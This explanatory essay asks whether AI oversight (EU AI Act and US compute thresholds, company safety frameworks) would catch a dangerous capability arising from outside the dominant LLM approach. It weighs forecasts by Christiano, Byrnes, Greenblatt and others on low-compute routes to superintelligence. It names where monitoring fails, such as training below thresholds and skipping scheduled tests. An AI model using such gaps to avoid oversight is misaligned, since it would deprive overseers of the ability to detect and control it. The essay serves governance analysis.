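# AI capability surprises from outside the dominant research approach, and whether oversight would catch the next one

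## What an outside surprise is, and what AI oversight watches today

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tends to concentrate on one family of methods at a time. A field's dominant approach, or paradigm, is the family of methods that attracts most of its researchers, money and benchmarks. AI's current paradigm is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text and that developers usually train further to follow instructions and to reason. But several important AI capabilities of the past fifteen years began elsewhere. They were outside surprises, meaning capabilities that beat informed expectations and came from a neglected method or from people new to the field.

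Three cases come up most often. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, when most computer-vision groups relied on hand-designed visual features. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them, in a contest that structural biologists had run since 1994. Diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step, drew little attention when researchers first published the idea in 2015, but by 2022 they had replaced the leading method of image generation.

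Laws and company safety policies now focus mainly on LLMs trained with very large amounts of computation. People disagree about whether this oversight would miss the next outside surprise. They disagree partly about history and forecasting, and partly about what the rules cover. The rules cover more in some places than a reader would expect from their headline numbers, and much less in others.

### Outside what?

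A result can come from outside the dominant method, the field that usually works on the problem, or the best-funded institutions. Diffusion came from outside the dominant method. Its inventors were machine-learning researchers working on a standard machine-learning problem, but few others were pursuing their idea. DeepMind came from outside the field when it entered the protein contest, since it had no standing in structural biology, but it had Google's money and used deep learning, which was by then the dominant method in AI. The Toronto team, a professor and two graduate students, came from outside the best-funded institutions. It was also more or less an outsider in the other two senses, because it had made its name in neural networks, which were then out of fashion in computer vision.

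These differences matter because each kind of monitoring misses a different kind of outsider. An authority that tracked spending by the richest companies would have noticed DeepMind but missed Toronto. One that tracked a single method could have missed diffusion, even inside a large company.

A surprise must also contradict an expectation. Almost any breakthrough can look inevitable or miraculous in hindsight, so a claim of surprise is weak unless someone wrote down a forecast beforehand or a performance measure had run long enough to show a trend. Contests such as ImageNet provide such a trend. A jump away from the trend is a discontinuity, and its size is measured in years of earlier progress. If the winning error rate in a contest had fallen by one percentage point a year and then fell by eight points at once, the jump would equal eight years of progress at the old rate. Warning time is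 the interval between the first published sign of an approach and the capability that surprised people. It can be long even when the surprise is real, because people may not have read the early work or taken it seriously.

A surprising capability is not necessarily dangerous. When a system labelled photographs better than expected in 2012, it threatened nobody's safety. Dangerous capabilities can also come straight from the dominant approach. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups argue that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities during 2026. Mythos is an LLM, the kind of system lawmakers had in mind from the start. A rule that overlooks an outside surprise therefore fails only if the surprise is also dangerous, and dangerous surprises are rarer than either surprises or dangerous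 capabilities.

### Why regulators count operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Training compute is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

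For most LLMs a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The six comes from counting. For every token the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and then about four more operations per parameter to work out how each parameter should change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

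6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The formula suits dense transformers, the plain form of the standard LLM design, in which every parameter is used to process every token. It would be wrong for many other designs. Regulation based on compute can still cover those designs, because a developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The guidelines give the example of an image diffusion model that took 200,000 chip-hours at half of a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, or roughly 10^23 FLOP. But nobody knows in advance how much capability a given amount of compute will produce in an unfamiliar architecture.

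People can roughly predict an LLM's error from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's error and its compute, data and size. Error falls quite smoothly as these grow, but practical capabilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3 language models, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such leaps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. The article argues that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, because a sum is either correct or incorrect.

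Compute is also a practical measure for regulators. It is quantitative, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an authority can verify it afterwards. Because advanced training runs cost millions of dollars, a compute threshold spares small companies and universities the paperwork. But this exemption also keeps their work out of regulators' sight, which is the source of the worry about outside surprises.

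The article recommends a compute threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, together with some mechanism for updating it. The reason is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. The article cites estimates that, for both image classifiers and LLMs, better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Effective compute is the raw count scaled up to account for this progress, so that models from different years can be compared. At that rate, three years bring four doublings, a factor of 16. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would then match one that needed 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. If a legal threshold is set in raw FLOP and never updated, models trained with that amount of compute therefore become more capable over time.

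### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act uses compute at two levels. The lower one helps to decide whether something is a general-purpose AI model. The Act defines such models by their generality, which is hard to check, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, added an indicative criterion in its guidelines of training compute above 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text. The Commission emphasises language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and says that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". The criterion describes AI in 2025 reasonably well, but it relies on generality continuing to arrive through language and pictures.

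The guidelines list models that do not count as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, ten times the criterion. Models built only for weather patterns or physical systems, or only to play chess or video games, are excluded because they do a narrow set of tasks and do not produce the listed outputs. A speech-transcription model produces text, but it is also excluded if it can do nothing else. A model that misses the criterion but "exceptionally" displays significant generality still counts as general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

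The higher level is 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. By the rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches this level after about 17 trillion tokens. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, though it may try to show that the presumption is wrong for its model. The count includes compute spent on generating private synthetic training data, even data later thrown away. It excludes exploratory research that produces only knowledge, and the training of a larger parent model from which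 the developer distils a smaller one.

The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and its guidance on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This power lets the EU look beyond compute and works well for a broadly capable model trained with little of it. But designation applies only to general-purpose models, so it excludes specialist systems, in biology for instance, however capable they are. And as long as compute remains the only trigger for notification, the provider of a model below the threshold has no duty to come forward, so someone else has to notice the model. The panel that might do so is new. According to the European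 Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its members took up their posts in June 2026, and by November they were still scoping their first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

Governments and experts have pressed the Commission to revise the 10^25 figure. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission was still uncommitted, with tens of models about to cross the threshold. The figure is still 10^25 in the consolidated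 law in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, and news coverage since then has shown no sign of a change. France and Germany were concerned about catching too many models of the familiar kind, and a higher threshold would not help detect an unfamiliar one.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to the open letter that Uuk summarises, enforcement is weakened because the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare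 about themselves. The letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

The Act also has rules based on what an AI system is for, regardless of compute. A system built for a listed use, such as hiring or law enforcement, counts as high-risk whatever its method. These rules will cover some specialist systems, but they take effect late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives their start dates as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

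### The United States

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. The biological threshold was unusual because it singled out a specialist kind of model because of its possible uses, and the state laws that followed have no equivalent.

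California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, so this law, too, excludes specialist systems. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. A newcomer with little revenue is exempt from that last requirement even if its model is above the compute threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year.

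New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to the Californian model, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. Both states set their compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's, and neither gave its officials a power like the Commission's to designate models below the threshold.

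### The companies' own triggers

Developers also decide for themselves when to run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. The early safety frameworks of the three leading American companies tied these tests to growth in effective compute. All three have since replaced those frameworks.

| Company | Early trigger for testing | Later approach |
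|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than a twofold rise in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Tests tied to deployment and to significant changes in capability (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | A sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular tests against alert thresholds for particular dangers (2025) |
| Anthropic | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar gains (2024) | Risk reports at intervals of three to six months (2026) |

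The old triggers were better suited to surprises than a fixed legal threshold, because effective compute accounts for better methods and OpenAI's wording explicitly included algorithmic breakthroughs. But to say that a model has four times the effective compute of its predecessor, a developer needs a scaling trend on which to place both, and a new method has no such trend until somebody has trained several models with it. Testing before release or on a fixed schedule avoids that problem and works for any architecture, though a capability that appears suddenly during training may go untested until the next scheduled date.

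Whatever triggers it, a framework applies only to the company that adopted it. A university group or small firm with a new method usually has none, and neither California nor New York requires one below 10^26 operations.

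## The view that new approaches still need scale and stay visible

A university group or start-up that trains a model with less than 10^25 FLOP has few duties under these rules, whatever its method. People who find this gap tolerable accept that outsiders have good ideas, but they expect a new method to work badly at first and to need a great deal of compute before it becomes powerful. Regulators already watch the organisations with that much compute, so a dangerous version would probably appear at one of them first.

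### Weak first versions

The best-known argument for expecting the first versions of a new approach to be weak comes from a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on how quickly AI would transform the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects an abrupt transformation, attacked the essay in September 2021, and the two then debated it in a chat channel. They weren't discussing regulation, but rules based on size work only if something like Christiano's position is true.

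Part of Christiano's engineering argument is that somebody could have built a slightly worse version of any very powerful system a little earlier. The timing of the first version therefore matters, and he thought people usually build it somewhat before the point at which it would be a very big deal. His example was Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, which was then new. He called its first demonstration "weak enough to be almost useless" and expected steady improvement. As he expected, coding assistants improved publicly over several years, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. But Codex was an LLM, so its history shows little about methods from outside the dominant approach.

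The other part is about competition. As the blogger Scott Alexander puts it in his summary of the debate, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a company will make any trivial change that would make its product ten times better. A single project may leap forward when its staff learn a trick, but the leaders of a crowded field have already used the tricks. Large jumps should therefore happen mainly where few people have tried.

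Christiano saw AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a jump of this kind. In a discussion with Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo rating scale. AlphaGo's successor was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which at that rate is 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on an estimate of roughly ten years ahead of schedule, twice his first guess. He attributed the jump to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the pace. He did not expect anyone to repeat this in an industry that had already invested trillions.

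Yudkowsky replied that technical advances often come "in places where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". Many companies were investing in software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's chips was building anything like it. This objection is more serious for outside surprises than for AI progress in general. The money now going into LLMs shows that people have searched hard for better LLMs, but it is much weaker evidence that they have searched hard among rival methods. The competition argument is therefore least reassuring about the methods an outside surprise would come from, though the engineering argument still applies to them.

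Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, also questioned this point. He argued that whether some algorithm unlike today's can reason about science as well as a person, without much compute, is a fact about the world, and that the gradual growth of ships and bridges is hardly evidence either way. In the same session of the debate, which Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky led, the researcher Carl Shulman answered that the historical record is relevant evidence. Thousands or millions of people have explored an enormous range of technologies, including computer science, and they have very rarely found one idea that beat everything else by a huge margin and had no weaker predecessors. It would be a "separate, additional miracle", he said, for such an idea to turn up just as AI began to speed up its own development.

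Shulman's reply supports a low but not negligible probability. Christiano still put the chance of an abrupt transformation at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### Who gains when methods improve

Suppose that a newcomer does find a much better method and everyone learns it. The largest spenders may still get the furthest with it, for reasons set out by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write a model's performance as a function of money:

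p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the number of dollars spent on training compute, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance p, such as accuracy on a test. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement lowers the cost of a given performance, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Either also increases the performance a given budget buys, and this performance effect helps the richest developers as much as anyone.

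In this example, developer A trains with 10^26 FLOP and developer B with 10^24. A dangerous capability needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, so neither developer has it. Researchers then publish three new algorithms in turn, each ten times as efficient as the one before. The table shows how many FLOP today's methods would need to match each developer's training run.

| Shared improvement | Developer A | Developer B |
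|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26, no capability | 10^24, no capability |
| Tenfold | 10^27, has it | 10^25, no capability |
| Hundredfold | 10^28, has it | 10^26, no capability |
| Thousandfold | 10^29, has it | 10^27, has it |

B gets the capability only after methods improve a hundredfold beyond what A needed. If better algorithms effectively double compute every nine months, that takes about five years. Pilz and colleagues also report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years. On a constant budget, B would then wait a little over three and a half years. But the leaders' budgets have grown. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. A would therefore probably reach the capability sooner and lengthen its lead.

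In those years, A's engineers and the authorities can test the capability, warn others and build defences before it spreads. They cannot count on the thresholds to catch B later, because B will still be training with less than 10^25 FLOP when it reaches the same capability. Pilz and colleagues therefore claim only that watching the largest spenders deals with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

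The calculation assumes that everyone gets the better algorithm. Pilz and colleagues worry mostly about secrecy among the leaders. OpenAI, for example, published the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy lengthens A's lead. A newcomer's secrecy would shorten it, but if B alone had the tenfold improvement, it would still be ten times behind A. B would need a hundredfold improvement to draw level and a five-hundredfold one to reach the capability.

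A 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. By Christiano's reading, the transformer matched earlier translation systems with about a tenth of the compute for English to French and a hundredth for English to German. Even the larger saving, if kept secret, would only have brought B level with A.

The model also depends on the assumption that more compute keeps producing useful gains. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that more compute brought almost no advantage. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar ceiling, since a poison that is already effective doesn't need to be improved. Pilz and colleagues add that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

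Pilz and colleagues also accept that some dangers may first arise in specialised models that need little compute. The early version of AlphaFold they cite used about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total. Compute was not the scarce resource there, so having more of it would not have put A ahead. The argument is strongest for general-purpose models, where they expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first.

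### The threshold as a first filter

If dangerous capabilities usually reach A years before B, a regulator can start by looking for A. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds on this basis. They treat compute as only a crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's error, error with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each link is loose. They therefore argue that crossing a threshold should trigger only fairly light duties, such as notifying the authorities and testing the model. The test results, which are a better indicator of risk, should then determine whether the developer must take more burdensome precautions.

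Regulators in other fields already use scale to decide what to examine. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform with a large audience is a sensible place to look for harm, though the size of its audience does not prove that it does any.

Training compute suits this job partly because cloud companies can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design. It also indicates how much a developer can pay, and a company that can afford a 10^26 FLOP run can also afford to test the resulting model. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of that size would cost about $70 million, and for a 10^25 FLOP run about $7 million, assuming an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip.

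Without a filter, somebody would have to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that this would mean thousands of evaluations of models that could be predicted to pose no risk. Large companies could afford this, but many start-ups could not. The article concedes that universal testing might catch some dangerous models that a filter would miss, but judges the cost too high.

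It also considers models such as OpenAI's o1, which gain much of their ability from later training and from extra computation while answering. It suggests that regulators could count that compute too, or extend the rules to any model as capable as those above the threshold. The second option would do more to cover an unfamiliar method, but it requires measuring each model's capabilities, and the threshold was meant to spare small firms that work.

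Heim and Koessler admit that training compute would become a worse guide if something replaced deep learning. They expect any such shift to be gradual but offer little argument for this, so their case depends on reasons like Christiano's. A gradual shift also helps only if regulators adjust in time, and the EU has not changed its 10^25 FLOP threshold since the AI Act became law in 2024.

### How soon a new approach might come

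Some critics say LLMs will never lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and conclude that AGI is too distant to worry about. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander grants the premise but disputes the conclusion. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time should last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within five years.

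His figures fit a simple formula. If an approach has led for t years, the chance that something replaces it within the next x years is

x / (t + x)

With t = 9 and x = 3, this gives 3/12, or 25%. The formula treats the present as a random moment in the approach's period of dominance, so there is a 25% chance that at least three-quarters of that period is over. Since nine years have passed, at most three would then remain. The same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait will be longer than 27 years.

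Alexander expects the next paradigm to reach full size inside the leading laboratories, which matters most for oversight because regulators already watch those companies. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and he attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which the laboratories have now done. He argues that they have no reason to gamble on something else while LLMs keep improving with scale. If the improvement stops, he expects them to spend "a few months of confusion" trying proposals they already know about, and then to continue scaling from where they left off.

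The 25% figure is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on which advance the count starts from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, and counting from there would give a 25% chance within eight months. The list also has multi-layer neural networks in 1967 and then nothing until 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1976, nine years after the 1967 landmark, would have estimated a 25% chance of another by 1979. The rule also gave a 21% chance of a wait as long as the actual one, so this history does not refute it. But a forecast consistent with waits of both three and thirty-four years does little to help a regulator plan.

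Alexander also assumes that important advances keep arriving at a roughly constant pace, because the growing number of researchers makes up for the problems getting harder. He suspects that AI's own contributions will speed this up. The transformer was a smaller jump than the 2012 ImageNet network, and Christiano thought later jumps would shrink further as the field grew. If he is right, Alexander's 25% is too high. It may be too high for AGI in any case, since the next advance as big as the transformer might not be the one AGI requires.

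The claim that scaling resumes where it stopped holds only if the new method runs well on the chips the laboratories already own and its inventors publish it or sell it to the laboratories. The method must also benefit from all that compute, but the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a future approach to need very little. If the leading laboratories avoid unproven methods while LLMs still improve, outsiders will do much of the exploring. The laboratories could then scale up an outsider's result in months rather than five years. Regulators would know which companies to watch but would have much less time to act.

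### What would count against this view

Christiano said in 2021 that he would find it very surprising if, in a few years, one clever idea helped as much as quadrupling the compute. His view would be contradicted outright if teams of ten or twenty people made hundredfold gains over the best existing systems as AI came close to transforming the economy. He already counted the transformer and AlphaFold as some evidence against it.

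The clearest counterexample would be a method that worked well at once, needed little compute and stayed secret. Observers would have no weak early version to notice, the compute filter would miss it, and the largest spenders could not use it to get ahead. If the method did need scale, its inventors would have to buy or rent many chips, and suppliers would see the order.

Publication gives less protection than that, because a large enough improvement removes A's lead even when everyone can use it. If the first improvement in the example were thousandfold, A and B could both immediately train a model with the dangerous capability. The EU's systemic-risk rules would require A to evaluate its model, but would require the same of B only if the European Commission noticed B's model and designated it.

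## The view that a cheap new approach could arrive without warning

Steven Byrnes, whose safety research draws on the study of the brain, predicts that a small group will build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly everything, with few chips and almost no warning. A compute filter would probably miss such a project. He makes this prediction in a two-part 2025 essay defending the idea of "foom", a very fast rise in AI capabilities. He thinks LLMs will never reach superintelligence and that the approach that does is probably 5 to 25 years away. He estimates that over 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance plan as if LLMs will lead smoothly to superintelligence.

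### An algorithm that nobody has found

Byrnes starts from the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a nearly uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. The instructions for growing it have to fit in a genome of some 25,000 genes, along with those for the rest of the body. Evolution had little time to change the design after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", a learning algorithm very different from an LLM's, and that somebody will eventually work out what it is.

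The brain proves that some physical system can do what people do, but it is weaker evidence that the system is simple. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the brain's algorithm is probably much more complex than an LLM's. He added that LLMs took many years of research to reach their present level, even though a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern one. Another reader suspects that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, which would leave less to discover. Byrnes replies that people easily overstate the brain's complexity. Even if they do, Greenblatt's example shows that a method with a short description can take a long time to make work.

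A sceptic might say that if a far better algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. This is close to Christiano's argument that crowded fields leave few large gains unclaimed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that people could have made years earlier, but he lists some exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also points to causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. These cases show that good ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, but few come from a field where thousands of well-paid specialists were looking for that kind of improvement.

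As more direct evidence, one reader pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, match it but don't substantially beat it. The reader inferred that most gains come from scale and that the choice of algorithm matters less. Another answered that the designs might share a bottleneck because they share an overall approach. That seems right, since all of them are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text. Their similar results suggest that small changes to the transformer won't produce a leap, but they can't rule out a leap from a learning method outside that family.

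### A thousandth of the compute

Byrnes argues that the scaling laws measured on LLMs give no information about a different kind of learner. Even within language modelling, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that transformers and an older design, the LSTM, followed different scaling curves.

His own guess comes from his views about what the brain computes. He thinks a single gaming graphics card could run an AI as capable and as fast as a person, and could even train it from scratch. He also gives the estimate in another form, as a thousand times less training compute than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. His benchmark is OpenAI's GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP:

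2 × 10^25 ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

The two versions aren't quite consistent. A gaming card that sustained 10^14 operations per second would perform about 3 × 10^21 in a year and need more than six years to reach the larger figure. Byrnes accepts that one card might be slow and expects researchers to use something like ten of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, ten H100s would finish in about two months.

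Both figures are guesses, and Byrnes doesn't defend them in the essay. One reader objected that the brain has around 100 trillion connections. If each corresponds to a one-byte parameter, the model would fill 100 terabytes, about three thousand times the memory of the largest gaming card sold in 2025. The reader admitted that equating connections with parameters is very rough. Another reader estimated that a person's brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP over a lifetime, which cost about $200,000 to buy in 2025. That is fifteen times Byrnes's larger figure, but still far below the EU's 10^25 threshold and affordable for a small company. His conclusion about regulation therefore holds even if a gaming card isn't enough, as long as somebody can find an algorithm about as efficient as the brain's before finding a wasteful version of it.

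Greenblatt disputes this last point. He expects the first useful version to need perhaps a thousand times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and therefore to appear on a very large cluster. He thinks someone with far more hardware would have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The leading laboratories already own such clusters, so regulators would be looking in the right place.

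### Why progress would come late

Byrnes rejects this sequence because the two kinds of AI learn differently. An LLM starts by imitating human writing, which makes it useful long before it can match an expert. He expects a brain-like system to resemble AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess from scratch by playing against itself. The brain-like system would look like a toy for most of its development, because LLMs would already do everything it could do, and do it better. By the time it did something impressive that LLMs could not, its inventors would have solved nearly all the hard problems.

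He estimates that getting from that point to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast published in 2025, put the figure at millions. He expects the step to take two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run passing both points within a week. Once a system learns as well as a person, its developers can give it more neurons, run it faster and copy it. He argues that anyone who predicts a gradual rise has to name something that would hold the system at an intermediate level despite hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of anything.

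Greenblatt thinks early versions of a new approach would waste compute and take time to improve, as LLMs did. He also thinks developers would combine the approach with imitation of human data to get a useful product sooner. Byrnes doubts that this would help, arguing that a person with a reflex to repeat odd remarks would probably learn less than one who asks what they mean. Greenblatt answers that nobody needs to install such a reflex, and that LLMs gain general skill from training on large amounts of human-written code.

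Byrnes and Greenblatt also read the history of Go differently. Byrnes compares LLMs to the Go programs that existed before AlphaGo, and his future approach to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt notes that Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability. From the published training curve of AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, he estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If the comparison holds, he says, LLMs will do a large share of human work before the new approach overtakes them, and the new approach will use vast computing resources when it does. AlphaGo came from a well-funded laboratory, which fits Greenblatt's forecast better on this last point. But a factor of 300 is much less reassuring if the starting point needs as little compute as Byrnes thinks, because 300 times 3 × 10^21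 FLOP is still less than 10^24.

### What rules and campaigns would miss

A model trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP is at 1/500 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 1/5,000 of California's threshold for a frontier model. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to use the method once it is known. He thinks governments would be only marginally safer if they knew where every giant data centre was and what code it was running.

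Tests before release might not help either. He thinks superintelligence may well appear while its developers are still experimenting and have no product to release. A single capability evaluation is also less informative for a system that keeps learning, since the system could fail a test one week and pass it the next. Tests on a fixed schedule would catch more, but only at companies that run them.

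Byrnes thinks public campaigns also miss the work that worries him, in which researchers try out ideas on small models and publish the results. Many of these researchers describe their work in terms that sound like safety, such as "robustness" or "controllability", and he believes they are sincere. When campaigners attack LLMs, these researchers can agree and present their own work as the alternative. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that its message is about dangerous capabilities, however people produce them. Another reader thought limits on compute might even bring the new approach sooner, because laboratories that could no longer buy larger clusters would have to look for efficient methods. Nobody has tested that prediction, but it shows a real weakness in rules that restrict only scale.

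### The Riemann hypothesis after the proof

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight that money had not produced. Posed in 1859, it concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Anyone who proved it would win $1 million and lasting fame. Byrnes said nobody had found a proof, presumably because it was hard to find. He added that billions of dollars from companies might or might not have changed that, and that a proof could take a long time to find and still be elegant.

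On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with the company's LLM, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are both correct.

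This strengthens the analogy in one way, because a solution existed that generations of able people had missed. It also arrived much earlier than informed people expected. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had given a 10% chance that even one more of the Millennium problems, the prize problems that include Riemann, would be solved by the end of the year.

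The way the proof came about mostly favours Byrnes's critics. Companies spent billions and more on LLMs, though not on the Riemann hypothesis itself, and an LLM then helped to prove it. Weaker results were also made public first. In August, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a longstanding lower bound for the share of the zeta function's zeros that obey it. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis. Christiano would predict this pattern, but it left little time to prepare, because the full proof came about fifteen weeks after the August announcement.

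It is too early to say whether the solution is simple in hindsight, but so far it looks more like a very large combination of known tools than a single neglected trick. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000 within five days. Byrnes expects similarly rapid simplification in AI once the main idea is known. But the shorter version of the proof is still long, and it relies on a large library of existing mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

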